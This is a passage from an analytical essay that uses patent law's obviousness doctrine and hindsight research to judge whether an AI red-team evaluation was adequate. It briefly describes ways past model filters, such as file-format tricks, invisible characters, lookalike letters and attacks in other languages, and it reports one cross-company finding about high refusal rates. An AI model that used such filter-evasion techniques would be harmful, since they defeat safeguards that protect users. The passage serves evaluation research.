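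Suppose a developer's staff discover in March that requests inside a certain file format get past the model's filters. They don't tell the outside team that tests the model in June. A rival company privately knows of another way past the filters. The outside team misses both methods, the developer releases the model in July, and attackers later find both. Whether the testing was adequate depends on whose knowledge the notional red-teamer is assumed to have.

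| Rule | File-format flaw | Flaw known to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Public knowledge only | She doesn't know of it | She doesn't know of it |
| Public knowledge and the developer's own | She knows of it | She doesn't know of it |
| Everything known to anyone | She knows of it | She knows of it |

Counting only public knowledge is the easiest rule to apply, because anyone can check publication dates. But it lets a developer that knows about an unpublished vulnerability excuse itself by arguing that an outsider would not have known about it.

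Counting everything known to anyone goes too far the other way, because the developer couldn't learn what its rival is hiding, however hard it worked. Patent law has a narrow precedent for counting secret knowledge. In the United States, an earlier patent application can count as prior art from the day it was filed, even though outsiders couldn't read it until later. In Europe, such an application can be used to show that an invention is not new, but not that it was obvious. The American rule helps decide which of two inventors has the better claim, without blaming the later one for not having read a secret document. It is a poor guide here because judging a safety test inadequate does assign blame.

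The best rule holds the developer responsible for public knowledge and for everything else it knew, including anything a government or another company told it in confidence. The outside team should answer only for public knowledge and whatever the developer passed on. In the example, the team may have done competent work, but the developer relied on a test it had reason to know was incomplete when it released the model.

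Under this rule, a developer that investigates more will know more and face a higher standard, so it might prefer not to look. This risk is limited, because a developer that finds and fixes a flaw is not penalized for having known about it, and one that avoids looking must still match what a tester with public knowledge would have found. The rule also works only if somebody can read the developer's internal records. The EU's AI Office can demand them, but a contractor usually cannot.

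### Choosing the reference date

Suppose another company builds an office assistant that reads its users' email, and events in 2026 run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | An outside team finishes testing |
| 24 June | Researchers publish technique A |
| 1 July | The company approves release |
| 18 August | Researchers publish technique B |
| 9 October | An attacker steals a customer's files |

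Both techniques work on the assistant, and the team tried neither. If the reference date is 12 June, the notional red-teamer knows about neither technique, and the company is blameless whichever one the attacker used. If the date is 1 July, she could know about A but not B. If it is 9 October, she could know about both.

The outside team should be judged as of the end of testing, because it could hardly have tried a technique that nobody had published. Using that date for the company as well would let it test in January, release in July and ignore everything researchers learned in between, even though its decision to release relied on the test still being good on 1 July.

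By then technique A had been public for a week. A week-old paper is not common general knowledge, so the judge also has to ask whether the notional red-teamer would have looked for it. She probably would have, because searching for new attacks just before release takes perhaps an hour, and trying one on a finished system might take a day. If the attacker used A, the company's evaluation was probably inadequate even though the outside team did nothing wrong.

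If the attacker used B, the release on 1 July was still reasonable. Judging it by what was known on the date of the harm would blame the company for failing to predict the future. However, the company kept the assistant running after 18 August, so later knowledge can make its operation of the assistant in September careless.

Patent law has no equivalent of this second judgment, because a court tests a patent for obviousness as of its original date, even if the field has since advanced. American product liability law is closer. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a seller may have to warn customers about a danger that it discovers, or should have discovered, after the sale. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also change the system for every user. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* notes that a developer can't fix the copies of a model that the public has downloaded. Retesting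 such a model may still show whom to warn, but the developer has more reason to test thoroughly before release.

New publications shouldn't always trigger a new test. Suppose trying a technique on the assistant costs $3,000, and a successful attack would cause an expected loss of $400,000 if the company left the flaw open. If the technique has a 10 percent chance of working, testing it is worth up to $40,000, so the company should try it. If the technique was designed for image generators and has only a 0.5 percent chance, testing it is worth at most $2,000, and the company can reasonably skip it.

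In practice, collecting new attacks and running them in batches would take less work. Srivastava and colleagues say that red-teaming has to be repeated in cycles, especially when the application's structure changes. If the company had run a cycle every month, it would have tried B by 18 September at the latest, three weeks before the theft.

### Judging a missed flaw after the incident

Even with the right date, a judge has to ignore which technique worked. Experiments suggest that people are bad at this. Mandel's *A Nonobvious Comparison* describes studies in which mock jurors read about a field, its prior art and a problem an inventor had faced. One group then judged whether a solution would have been obvious. Another read the same account with one extra sentence revealing what the inventor had done, and judged whether that would have been obvious.

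Mandel based the two problems on patents that had ended up in court. One inventor wanted to teach baseball pitching without individual lessons, and marked the finger positions on the ball. The other wanted a fishing lure that tasted salty, and put salt in the plastic. Knowing the inventor's solution roughly doubled the share of people who thought it was obvious.

Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious after All*, repeated the basic comparison with students and the new problem of designing a cheap toothbrush that cleans as well as floss and an ultrasonic brush do. They also found an effect, though a smaller one.

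| Problem | Obvious, without seeing the solution | Obvious, after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball (two studies combined) | 34% | 71% |
| Fishing lure | 23% | 54% |
| Toothbrush | 48% | 70% |

All three differences are statistically significant. (Lunney and Johnson give 59 percent, not 54, for the people who saw the solution to the lure problem.)

Lunney and Johnson nevertheless doubt that these differences show a bias. They object that Mandel asked one group about "a" solution and the other about "this" solution, which are different questions. The participants also had about a page of information, whereas real jurors hear both sides' experts. Most importantly, a difference between two groups doesn't show which group is closer to the truth. Both patents Mandel used had divided the judges who heard the cases, so the low figures from people without hindsight may be the wrong ones.

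To investigate, Lunney and Johnson told a third group that somebody had solved the toothbrush problem, and showed them four possible solutions without identifying the real one. Only 38 percent called the real one obvious, not significantly different from the 48 percent in the group that had seen no solution. A fourth group wrote down their own ideas before seeing the same four solutions, and 58 percent of them called the real one obvious. Lunney and Johnson suggest that working on the problem made these people think more like skilled practitioners, and that hindsight may have a similar effect on lay jurors, who otherwise overestimate how hard a technical problem is.

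The idea is interesting, but the evidence for it is thin. The third and fourth groups had about 50 people each, and the difference between them was only weakly significant (*p* = 0.07). Also, a student who has written down an idea for a toothbrush still lacks a dental engineer's expertise. Their criticism of Mandel's wording is stronger, and somebody should repeat the experiment with the same question for both groups.

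*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) is the closest study to a missed AI flaw, and it avoids some of these problems because it concerns a precaution. It compares foresight and hindsight in judging liability for an accident. Temple Law School describes an experiment about whether a city should hire people to tend a bridge that a flood might wreck. Only 24 percent of those who didn't know about an accident thought it should. Mandel reports that hindsight changed the decisions of 34 percent of mock jurors in Kamin and Rachlinski's study, which would raise the 24 percent to about 58 percent.

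Technical training may not solve the problem. In *The Road Not Taken*, Tan (2023) used records of patent examiners who rejected applications as obvious and then changed their minds after the applicants objected. Tan argues that examiners are more likely to overestimate obviousness when an inventor has moved into unfamiliar technology. Once one approach has succeeded, it is hard to see why the others had looked reasonable. Much of AI red-teaming involves unfamiliar technology, so an expert witness could easily make the same mistake about a new jailbreak.

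A judge shouldn't ignore the incident, because a missed flaw is some evidence of bad testing. Suppose the testers were equally likely to have been careful or careless. If careful testers would have found the flaw 30 percent of the time and careless ones 10 percent, learning that they missed it lowers the chance that they were careful from 50 to 44 percent. If hindsight convinces the judge that careful testers would have found it 90 percent of the time, that chance seems to fall to 10 percent. The inference is sound in both cases, but in the second it relies on an estimate that hindsight has inflated.

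### Ways to resist hindsight

Patent law's usual defences against hindsight don't seem to work very well. Mandel tested a warning to jurors about hindsight, the *Graham* framework, and the Federal Circuit's old requirement of a suggestion to combine earlier work, and none significantly reduced hindsight bias. Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, adds that evidence such as commercial success does not cure it either. Ackermann (2023), in *A Plea for Less Hindsight in the Inventive Step Test*, argues that the European Patent Office's standard method relies on hindsight to select the closest prior art and define the problem to solve.

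Hindsight can also affect the description of the skilled person. Mandel criticises a Federal Circuit decision about treating ear infections with an antibiotic. The trial court had defined the skilled person as a paediatrician or general practitioner, but the Federal Circuit said such a doctor could not have developed the treatment and chose a specialist with training in drug formulation instead. This reasoning is circular, because anyone defined as able to make the invention will probably find it obvious. Choosing the members of a notional red team to suit the attack that succeeded would be the same error.

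Mandel, in *Patently Non-Obvious II*, recommends splitting the decision at the patent office so that someone judges obviousness before learning what the invention was. This would be easier for AI testing, because an investigator can often restore the old version of the system. The investigator could give it to several competent teams, with the access and time the original decision called for, and see how many find the flaw. If 4 of 12 teams found it, the estimated chance of a competent team finding it would be 33 percent, though with so few teams the true figure could plausibly be from 10 to 65 percent.

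Human testers may have heard about the incident or learned the technique since. An AI tester could avoid this hindsight if its training ended before the reference date and it had no internet access. Its results would show what that particular model could have found, which is not quite the same as what an ordinary tester could have found.

Adapting Lunney and Johnson's third group would take less work. An expert could read about the system and four possible flaws, only one of them real, and estimate how likely a competent tester was to find each. The investigator should vary the order of the flaws, because in the toothbrush experiment 90 percent of the third group called the first solution obvious and only 6 percent called the last one obvious.

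### Whether AI makes everything obvious

The notional red-teamer's abilities, like her knowledge, depend on the date, and AI is changing them quickly. The law professor Ryan Abbott made the corresponding argument about patents in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019). He argues that the skilled person uses whatever tools are normal in the field, so as machines capable of inventing become normal, the skilled person should become someone who uses one, and eventually the machine itself. Courts would then ask whether such a machine could readily reproduce the invention. As the machines improved, more inventions would be too obvious to patent, until nearly all were. Abbott accepts that result because a society whose machines invent so easily would have less need to encourage invention with patents.

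The argument is convincing about ordinary tools. Nobody would judge a modern engineer's ability by what engineers could do without computers. It is less convincing when extended from a person with a tool to the tool alone, because "ordinary skill" describes the people who work in a field. The argument also assumes that a machine that can reproduce an invention today could have done so on the relevant date, and testing that would require an old version of the machine.

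epi Information's *Generative AI and the Problem Solution Approach* sets out one position in European patent law, that language models change nothing because the skilled person is a legal fiction who does not use real tools. On this view, a model's answer would count only if it was actually available before the relevant date. This keeps the date clear, but it seems odd to imagine a person with access to every publication and no access to the software people use to read them.

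The USPTO asked the public about these issues in April 2024, after earlier consultations had produced conflicting advice. Some people had said that AI cannot affect the standard because a machine is not a "person". Others expected widely available AI to raise the level of skill, but warned that it had not yet spread to every field. A car industry group and others thought that whatever AI contributed to an invention should count as obvious, at least unless the applicant could show otherwise.

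In its request, the USPTO asked whether the skilled person has to be human. It also asked about the enormous numbers of technical descriptions that AI can produce and nobody reads. It wanted to know whether these should count as prior art, whether the law should presume that the things they describe work, and whether there could eventually be too many for a diligent person to find the relevant ones.

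The same thing could happen in red-teaming if someone published millions of machine-written attacks. No tester would have read them all, so they would not be common general knowledge in the usual sense, but a tester could use a script to try every one without reading them. Software thus gives her knowledge nearly as complete as that of patent law's skilled person, whom *The Ghost in the Patent System* (Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen, 2022) calls "somewhat of a plodder".

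The USPTO's later guidance has not answered the office's questions about ordinary skill. In *Impact of the Proliferation of AI on Prior Art and PHOSITA*, the USPTO invited people to a public listening session. The office's November 2025 guidance addresses a separate question, who counts as the inventor when AI helped. Sterne Kessler's *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* explains that this guidance replaced the 2024 version and still requires a human inventor. The guidance compares generative AI to laboratory equipment and research databases, according to ETCentric's *Patent Office Updates Guidelines for Inventions Created by AI*. That comparison gives some support to treating AI as one of the skilled person's ordinary tools, but the guidance doesn't draw that conclusion. It binds examiners but not courts, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026).

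The patent office's own practice may matter more. IPWatchdog describes a pilot programme, launched in October 2025, that sends applicants the results of an AI prior-art search before an examiner begins work. If such searches become routine, it will be harder to argue that a diligent person could not have found an obscure document.

### Whether a red-teamer must use AI

A competent red-teamer in late 2026 should use AI for the work it does cheaply and well. Srivastava and colleagues report that ASTRAL, a system that writes its own test prompts, exposed substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed sets of prompts did. They also describe attacks that use invisible characters or lookalike letters, some of which got past widely used filters every time. A script can add such characters to thousands of prompts, while a person typing into a chat window would probably never try them.

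The best argument against requiring testers to use AI is that many have worked by hand. On the practice site that Mulla and colleagues studied, only about 5 percent of users automated anything. But those users were attempting puzzles on a public site, and the figures are from 2025 or earlier. In any case, after *The T.J. Hooper*, common practice is a weak excuse for not using a cheap tool that would expose a serious flaw in an afternoon.

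Using AI alone would also be insufficient. Srivastava and colleagues cite a study of 100 generative AI products, which found that automation increased coverage but human oversight remained indispensable. JailBench, written for Chinese, exposed weaknesses that English-centred tests had missed. An AI tester that starts from the English tests may well miss those weaknesses too. Srivastava and colleagues also warn that an attack success rate may change from one session to the next, so one clean automated run proves little.

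The software that grades the replies makes mistakes as well. Suppose an AI tester makes 10,000 attempts and 20 of them succeed. The grader recognises 90 percent of the successes but wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless replies. It will report about 118 successes, of which only 18 are real, and it will miss the other two. A competent red-teamer would have to read the flagged replies to find the real successes, and read a sample of the rest to estimate how many the grader misses.

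The notional red-teamer should have the AI tools that were available on the reference date to someone with the resources the decision called for. If the developer has a better attacking model that it hasn't released, she should have that too, for the same reason that she knows about the developer's secret findings. Abbott's argument then applies to her only in part. Missing a known attack that a script could have tried overnight is becoming inexcusable, even for a retailer testing a shopping agent. But a flaw that emerges only after 700,000 hours of computing, the amount OpenAI used to search GPT-5.6 for jailbreaks, is still well beyond what that retailer's tester could have found.

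## How courts and examiners diverge, and what that predicts for AI evaluation

Two judges can agree about what the hypothetical red-teamer knew and when, and still disagree about whether an evaluation was adequate. Patent law has long had this problem. In the United States, a patent office examiner decides whether to grant a patent, and a court may decide years later that the office should have refused it, even though both ask what would have been obvious to the skilled person.

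### One patent, two answers

Some of the difference comes from how much proof courts and examiners require. An examiner should reject an application if the invention was more likely than not obvious, a standard lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. *The Patent Act and the Artisan Perspective* (Golden, 2024) notes that courts presume a granted patent is valid, so someone who challenges one in court needs clear and convincing evidence.

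The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed this higher burden in *Microsoft v. i4i* (2011). A jury had awarded i4i $200 million over a feature of Microsoft Word. Microsoft argued that i4i's patent was invalid because i4i had sold a product containing the invention more than a year before applying. The patent office had never considered that product, so Microsoft wanted a lower burden, at least for evidence the office had not seen. The Court refused, though it accepted that a jury may give new evidence more weight. Justice Breyer added that the burden applies only to questions of fact. A challenger therefore needs clear and convincing evidence of what the prior art disclosed, for example, but whether those facts make the invention obvious is a legal question for the judge.

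Suppose a dispute depends only on whether a skilled pedal designer would have known that a certain sensor fitted a certain pedal. The examiner and the judge both put the chance at 60 percent. The examiner should reject the application. Courts put no number on "clear and convincing", but if it means about 75 percent, the judge should uphold the patent. Both decisions are right, even though the examiner and the judge imagined the same designer and weighed the evidence in the same way.

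Courts and examiners may also be judging slightly different inventions. An examiner gives a patent's claims, the numbered clauses that define what it covers, their broadest reasonable reading, because the applicant can still narrow the wording. A court gives them the meaning they would have had to a skilled person who had read the whole patent. An examiner might read "fastener" to include glue and reject a claim because somebody had already glued a sensor to a pedal. A court might conclude from the rest of the patent that "fastener" meant only screws and bolts, which would make the glued sensor weaker evidence against the claim.

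The patent office also has a trial board, which reconsiders granted patents when a challenger asks. The board used the broad reading until November 2018, when the office told it to read claims as courts do. The board still requires only a preponderance of the evidence.

| | Examiner | Trial board | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof needed against the patent | More likely than not | More likely than not | Clear and convincing |
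| Reading of the claims | Broadest reasonable | As in court | Meaning to a skilled reader |
| Who argues | The applicant alone | Both sides | Both sides |

These differences cost Baxter, a medical company, more than $20 million in damages. In 2009 the Federal Circuit held that a rival, Fresenius, had failed to prove that some claims in Baxter's patent on a touch-screen kidney dialysis machine were obvious. But Fresenius had also asked the patent office to re-examine the patent during the lawsuit. The office found the same claims obvious, and in 2012 the Federal Circuit upheld that decision. It explained that the office needs less proof and that the examiner had relied on earlier patents that the trial had not squarely addressed. Neither result depended on a different view of the skilled person's training. In 2013 the court held that Baxter could no longer collect the damages.

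A real disagreement about the skilled person would be harder to detect. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen point out that the patent office's manual lets examiners indicate the level of skill "explicitly or implicitly". An examiner who rejects a claim because of three old patents may never describe the person who would have combined them. If a court later disagrees, nobody can tell whether the court and the examiner had different people in mind.

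### Variation between examiners

Examiners also differ from one another. The patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less by chance, and Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist used this to compare startups in *What Is a Patent Worth?* (2020). Startups that won a first patent by drawing a lenient examiner had 55 percent higher employment growth and 80 percent higher sales growth five years later. Assignment isn't entirely random, however, because some examiners specialise in particular technologies.

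Examiners may be lenient because they lack time, rather than because they have a different idea of ordinary skill. Frakes and Wasserman report that an examiner spends about 19 hours on an average application. As examiners are promoted, the office gives them less time for the same kind of work, and they grant more patents. A hurried examiner may fail to find the document that would have shown the invention was obvious.

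In *Are All Patent Examiners Equal?* (2002), Cockburn, Kortum and Stern tested whether such differences show up in court, using 182 patents whose validity the Federal Circuit had decided. They found no evidence that an examiner's experience or workload affected whether a patent survived, although examiners whose patents attracted more citations had more of them struck down. The sample was small and included only patents worth litigating, so it can't rule out an effect of experience on ordinary patents.

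*Low-Quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder* (2021), by de Rassenfosse, Griffiths, Jaffe and Webster, compared applications for the same invention that one country's office granted and another's refused. This let them distinguish an office that consistently applies a low standard from one that breaks its own. They estimated that under 10 percent of the patents each office granted fell below that office's own standard. Much of what looks like error from outside is therefore a consistent difference between offices. AI evaluation will need the same distinction, because training evaluators to be more consistent won't help if two organisations have deliberately chosen different thresholds.

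None of these studies observed the skilled person whom examiners had in mind. The best evidence on this comes from courts, which at least publish their reasons.

### Seven thousand opinions

In early 2021, Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen searched a public database and found 7,053 American court opinions that contained the word "patent" and a phrase such as "ordinary skill". Trained coders read a random sample of 690, including 367 from appeals, and answered a fixed list of questions about each. Over half of the 690 mentioned the skilled person when discussing obviousness, and a quarter when discussing the meaning of claims.

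The coders also graded how thoroughly courts had reasoned about the skilled person in 500 opinions, 318 of which contained at least one relevant holding. They called the reasoning shallow if the court gave little or no support for its holding. In one such case, about the drug interferon, the judges said only that they were satisfied a skilled person could make it from the patent's description. Reasoning was moderate if it had limited support, such as a dictionary definition of a disputed term. For the deepest grade, a court had to say who the skilled person was and use evidence to work out what that person would know or do.

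Trial courts reached the moderate grade in 12 percent of opinions and appeals courts in 6 percent. Neither reached the deepest grade in more than 3 percent. Courts also rarely cited the six factors from *Environmental Designs*. The most common factor, the type of problems encountered in the field, appeared in just over 4 percent of the opinions with a relevant holding.

Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen expected courts to reason more carefully about harder technology, since it is less clear whose skill counts when an invention combines distant fields. They found no significant relationship in 580 opinions. Courts referred to the skilled person only modestly more often after *KSR*, which had put that person at the centre of the obviousness test. Their use of phrases for the skilled person rose 16 percent, from 1.45 per thousand words in the five years before the decision to 1.68 in the five years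 after. Two later Supreme Court decisions that had seemed to give the skilled person a bigger role made no measurable difference.

The results for appeals are more surprising.

| What the appeals court did | Share of appeals with a holding on the skilled person |
|---|---|
| Adopted the lower court's factual findings | 74% |
| Adopted its legal conclusions | 69% |
| Reversed its factual findings | 4.5% |
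| Reversed its legal definition of who the skilled person is | Under 1% |
| Reversed its view of what the skilled person would do | 16% |

An earlier study found that the Federal Circuit reversed about 18 percent of rulings on issues other than the meaning of claims, and just under 10 percent on the issue it reversed least often. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen conclude that reversals over the skilled person are rarer than on any other issue. That is true of rulings on who the person is, such as what degree a pedal designer would have, but the reversal rate is 16 percent, close to the average, for rulings on what the person would do, such as whether the designer would have put the sensor on the pivot.

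### Why low reversal need not mean agreement

An appeals court can reverse only rulings that a party appeals. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen read the parties' briefs in 101 appeals. The briefs mentioned the skilled person 85 percent of the time, but in only 11 cases did anyone argue that the lower court had got the substance wrong. Appeals judges also defer to trial judges on facts, so they may uphold findings they would not have made themselves.

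Suppose an appeals court would have described the skilled person differently from the trial judge in 30 of 100 cases. The losing side challenges the description in four of those 30, and the court defers to the trial judge in three of the four. The court therefore reverses the description in 1 percent of cases, although it disagrees with the trial judge in 30 percent.

Golden gives good reasons why the parties might stay silent. Their pages and trial time are limited, and they expect judges to trust old documents more than a paid expert's account of an imaginary person. Often they agree on the level of skill or tell the court that it makes no difference. In one appeal, a patent owner complained that the patent office's board had assumed an expert's level of skill, but could not show where this had led to a wrong conclusion.

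Golden also doubts that a precise description would help much. If the skilled person has a mechanical engineering degree and four years' experience of designing plows, a judge without that background still doesn't know what such a person would find easy. Similarly, two judges can agree that the notional AI red-teamer has three years' experience of attacking models and still disagree widely about what she would try.

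In *How the Supreme Court Ghosted the PHOSITA*, Holbrook and Janis (2024) question the measurement. (PHOSITA stands for the person having ordinary skill in the art.) A judge might sift days of conflicting testimony about the skilled person and report the result in one sentence, which the coders would have graded as shallow. The objection is sound and limits what the study can show about how judges think. It matters less to anyone who has to follow the decision, such as a developer, because they can't learn from reasoning the judge left out of the opinion.

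### One figure or three

Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen blame the shallow reasoning on two unresolved problems. The first is that the skilled person is partly a factual description and partly a policy choice. Courts ask about the education of real workers in the field, then give the imaginary worker complete knowledge of the prior art and deny them an inventor's talent. Those choices may be sensible, but courts rarely explain their purpose. A judge can therefore list some qualifications and then decide what the person would have done, with only common sense to connect the two.

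The second problem is that courts use the same skilled person for several legal questions. Just over 35 percent of the 690 opinions discussed the skilled person on more than one legal issue, and the coders found none that explicitly distinguished the person for obviousness from the person for enablement. Yet the people who make a product may know very different things from the people who use it. In a 1967 case about hinges for beehives, the court held that the relevant skill for obviousness was in fasteners, not beekeeping.

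Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen propose three versions of the skilled person. For obviousness, they propose an active researcher who has picked up the unwritten knowledge of the laboratory. For enablement, they propose a user who relies almost entirely on written knowledge, so a patent would have to explain more. For the meaning of claims, they suggest someone who can read and interpret technical documents but can't do the experiments.

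Holbrook and Janis agree that defining the skilled person involves policy, but they don't think courts should use one skilled person for obviousness and another for enablement. They argue that scientists who repeat other people's work are often the same ones who innovate, and that a jury would struggle to keep two slightly different experts apart. They add that denying the user any unwritten knowledge is itself a policy choice about how much inventors should have to disclose, which Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen don't justify. Golden is also unconvinced by the split, though he notes that the statute refers to "a person having ordinary skill" for obviousness and "any person skilled in the art" for enablement. American courts treat the two phrases as equivalent.

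For AI, Holbrook and Janis have the stronger argument, because the people who could repeat a red-team exercise from its report are mostly the people who could have run it. The first diagnosis is harder to dismiss. The number of languages competent testers tried in November 2026 is a fact, but whether that number was enough is partly a policy question about how much risk the public should bear. A judge who answers both questions with "a competent tester would have done this" hides the policy question.

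### Four judges of one AI evaluation

A developer, an outside evaluator, the EU's AI Office and a court could all use the same hypothetical red-teamer as their standard and still disagree, because they would see different evidence, apply different burdens of proof and make their judgments at different times. They differ in these ways far more than patent examiners and judges do.

| Judge | Evidence | Burden of proof | Timing |
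|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything it knows, including unpublished results | Whatever its own policy requires | Before release |
| Outside evaluator | Its own tests and what the developer shares | None set by a general rule | Often just before release |
| AI Office | Documents and access that it can demand | For a fine, the Commission must find an intentional or negligent breach | Mostly after release |
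| American negligence court | Documents and testimony from both sides | The person suing must show that carelessness was more likely than not | After harm |

The outside evaluator usually has the weakest evidence. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with a cap on requests, which they reach before they can finish a large test. If such an evaluator finds the evidence insufficient and the developer finds it sufficient, they may still agree on what a competent tester would do. The developer may have seen results that the evaluator had no chance to produce.

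Different burdens of proof can lead to opposite verdicts on the same evidence. Suppose a developer has skipped a test, and everyone assessing the case thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the notional red-teamer would have run it. A developer whose policy tolerates only a 10 percent chance of inadequate testing should run the test before release. If it releases the model without the test and is sued, the claimant has to show a chance above 50 percent and will lose on this point. The court's decision would establish only that the claimant hadn't proved the testing careless, so it shouldn't be read as approval of the testing.

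Patent law sends nearly all its appeals to one specialist court, which can see when trial judges disagree, but no single body hears appeals from developers, auditors, the AI Office and American courts. The Commission's fines can be appealed to the EU's Court of Justice, an American verdict goes to another American court, and a developer's decision to release a model may never be reviewed. The judges of AI evaluations will therefore probably be less consistent than those in patent law. The patent experience also suggests that they may easily agree on a short description of the competent tester but disagree about what she would have tried, such as prompts in Amharic.

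### Testing the same system twice

The best way to find out how far evaluators agree is to have them test the same system separately. Government AI institutes have begun to do this through what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise to build a shared method.

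The network's third exercise, which Seah and colleagues describe, moved on to agents and added a cybersecurity strand to those on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. That is encouraging because the regulator that will judge others' evaluations has had to make the same practical choices itself.

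In that exercise, automated graders and people did not always agree, partly because opinions differed about the task and its context. If an agent gives a courier a customer's phone number, one grader may consider it a leak and another a normal part of delivery. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea followed this up with a joint test (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026), in which one agent performed perfectly in 58 percent of runs on Singapore's software but only 35 percent on Korea's.

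If each figure comes from ten runs of each of the six scenarios, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred, although repeated runs of a scenario aren't really independent. The institutes had agreed on nearly everything except the software. Two evaluators who had agreed on nothing in advance could easily differ by more, without either being incompetent. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* says both sides learned about running a test with several parties as well as about the agents.

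In a similar exercise in the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. Each also had results for its own models, so the two teams had examined much the same set. They agreed on some broad points. For example, both thought OpenAI's o3 did comparatively well, Anthropic on its tests of misaligned behaviour and OpenAI on its tests of resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI also found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of questions in its tests of false statements, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

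These results can't give a rate of agreement because the teams mostly asked different questions. The exercise was still valuable because each company exposed its models to tests it had not designed. Showing whether the teams shared an idea of competent testing would have required them to judge the same behaviour separately, with the same access and time, before seeing each other's results.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that outside assessors often design their research and analyse their results differently, and that the lack of technical standards makes those results hard to compare. Its member companies also want different things from outside assessment.

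### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 the leading AI companies began to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

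Embedding gives outside evaluators more of the evidence that developers have. An evaluator who can read internal test results and question the staff who produced them no longer has to guess what the developer knew. But embedding won't necessarily show how far evaluators agree with each other. Anthropic has only one embedded organisation, METR, so the only disagreement to observe there is between METR and the company. OpenAI has four, but if one studies a model's internal workings while another tests its behaviour, they may never judge the same thing. METR works in both companies, so it is well placed to notice if they have different ideas of adequate testing, and it could report this if its confidentiality terms allow.

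The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, had already asked for more. It sets five conditions:

1. evaluators are independent, control what they write, and take no payment that depends on their findings;
2. companies embed several organisations with different expertise;
3. evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms;
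4. companies cannot retaliate over unflattering conclusions;
5. evaluators get the same relevant access as senior staff who assess similar risks.

The second condition also asks companies to let evaluators share "how conclusions differ among evaluators and between evaluators and company employees". This is probably the letter's most useful line for anyone who wants a common standard. Patent judges already publish their disagreements as dissents. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen found 65 dissents that mentioned the skilled person. Only 12 of them discussed who that person was or how the law should treat them, but those 12 include some of the clearest complaints that the majority had substituted its own judgment for the skilled person's.

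Evaluators who publish a disagreement should state its cause. If one calls a test adequate and another doesn't, they may have had different access, required different levels of proof, or had different testers in mind. Only the last is a dispute about the notional red-teamer. The letter leaves such details open, and says that evaluators and companies need to standardise and enforce conditions like these. It points to the AEF-1 standard, an existing set of terms that a few evaluators have begun to use.

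### Writing down the assumed tester

The simplest remedy for inconsistency is to make every judge write down the kind of tester they assumed. Cotra (2026) makes a strong case for this kind of openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. If an evaluator says only that the testing "met professional expectations", the next evaluator has no stated standard to adopt or criticise.

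As Golden's plow designer illustrates, a finding that the competent tester has a degree and three years' experience would meet a formal requirement without settling anything. For the retailer's shopping agent, a judge might more usefully find that, by 2 November 2026, a competent tester with 20 days would have machine-translated her best attacks into at least ten languages. The judge would cite the published warnings that support this finding, and another judge could then dispute the number ten. The judge should record separately how much proof the decision required, so that nobody mistakes a different burden of proof for a different standard of tester.

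Some findings would reveal how to attack a system, and those would have to go in a confidential annex. Writing an extra page or two would also take time, but little compared with an evaluation that took weeks.

### Reference cases and calibration

Judges could also learn from shared reference cases. Each would include a system description, a log of the testing and an agreed verdict with reasons. The retailer's agent would make a reasonable first case, with one version where the team tried three languages and another where it tried thirteen. Cases help people understand what "competent" means when they find a definition too abstract.

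Reference cases can also mislead. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a patent that described 26 antibodies enabled skilled people to make a whole class of them, perhaps millions. The Court relied heavily on old cases about the telegraph, the light bulb and wood glue. Holbrook and Janis complain that it hardly considered whether the trial and error that Amgen's methods required was routine for antibody researchers. A reference case about a 2024 chatbot could mislead a judge in the same way in 2027 if the judge compared its facts with those of the new case without considering what testers had learned in between. Each reference case should therefore carry a reference date, and someone should be responsible for retiring old ones.

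A calibration exercise would measure whether any of this works. Several evaluators would judge the same set of evaluations separately, then compare their verdicts and reasons. The organisers must be careful about how they count agreement. Suppose two evaluators each judge 100 evaluations and each call 90 adequate. If they chose at random, they would still agree about

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent

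of the time. If they actually agree on 86, that sounds impressive, but of the ten evaluations that each called inadequate, they have only three in common. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

(0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22.

A kappa of 0.22 is poor, since 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen's own coding calls for the same caution. They had a second person code 200 opinions and report about 90 percent agreement, without correcting for chance. Many of their questions were about rare events, and two coders would agree on those most of the time by answering no.

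Calibration may also teach evaluators to agree on wrong verdicts. The exercise should include some systems whose flaws the organisers know, so that they can check the verdicts against those flaws and not just against the majority's opinion.

### One review body or many

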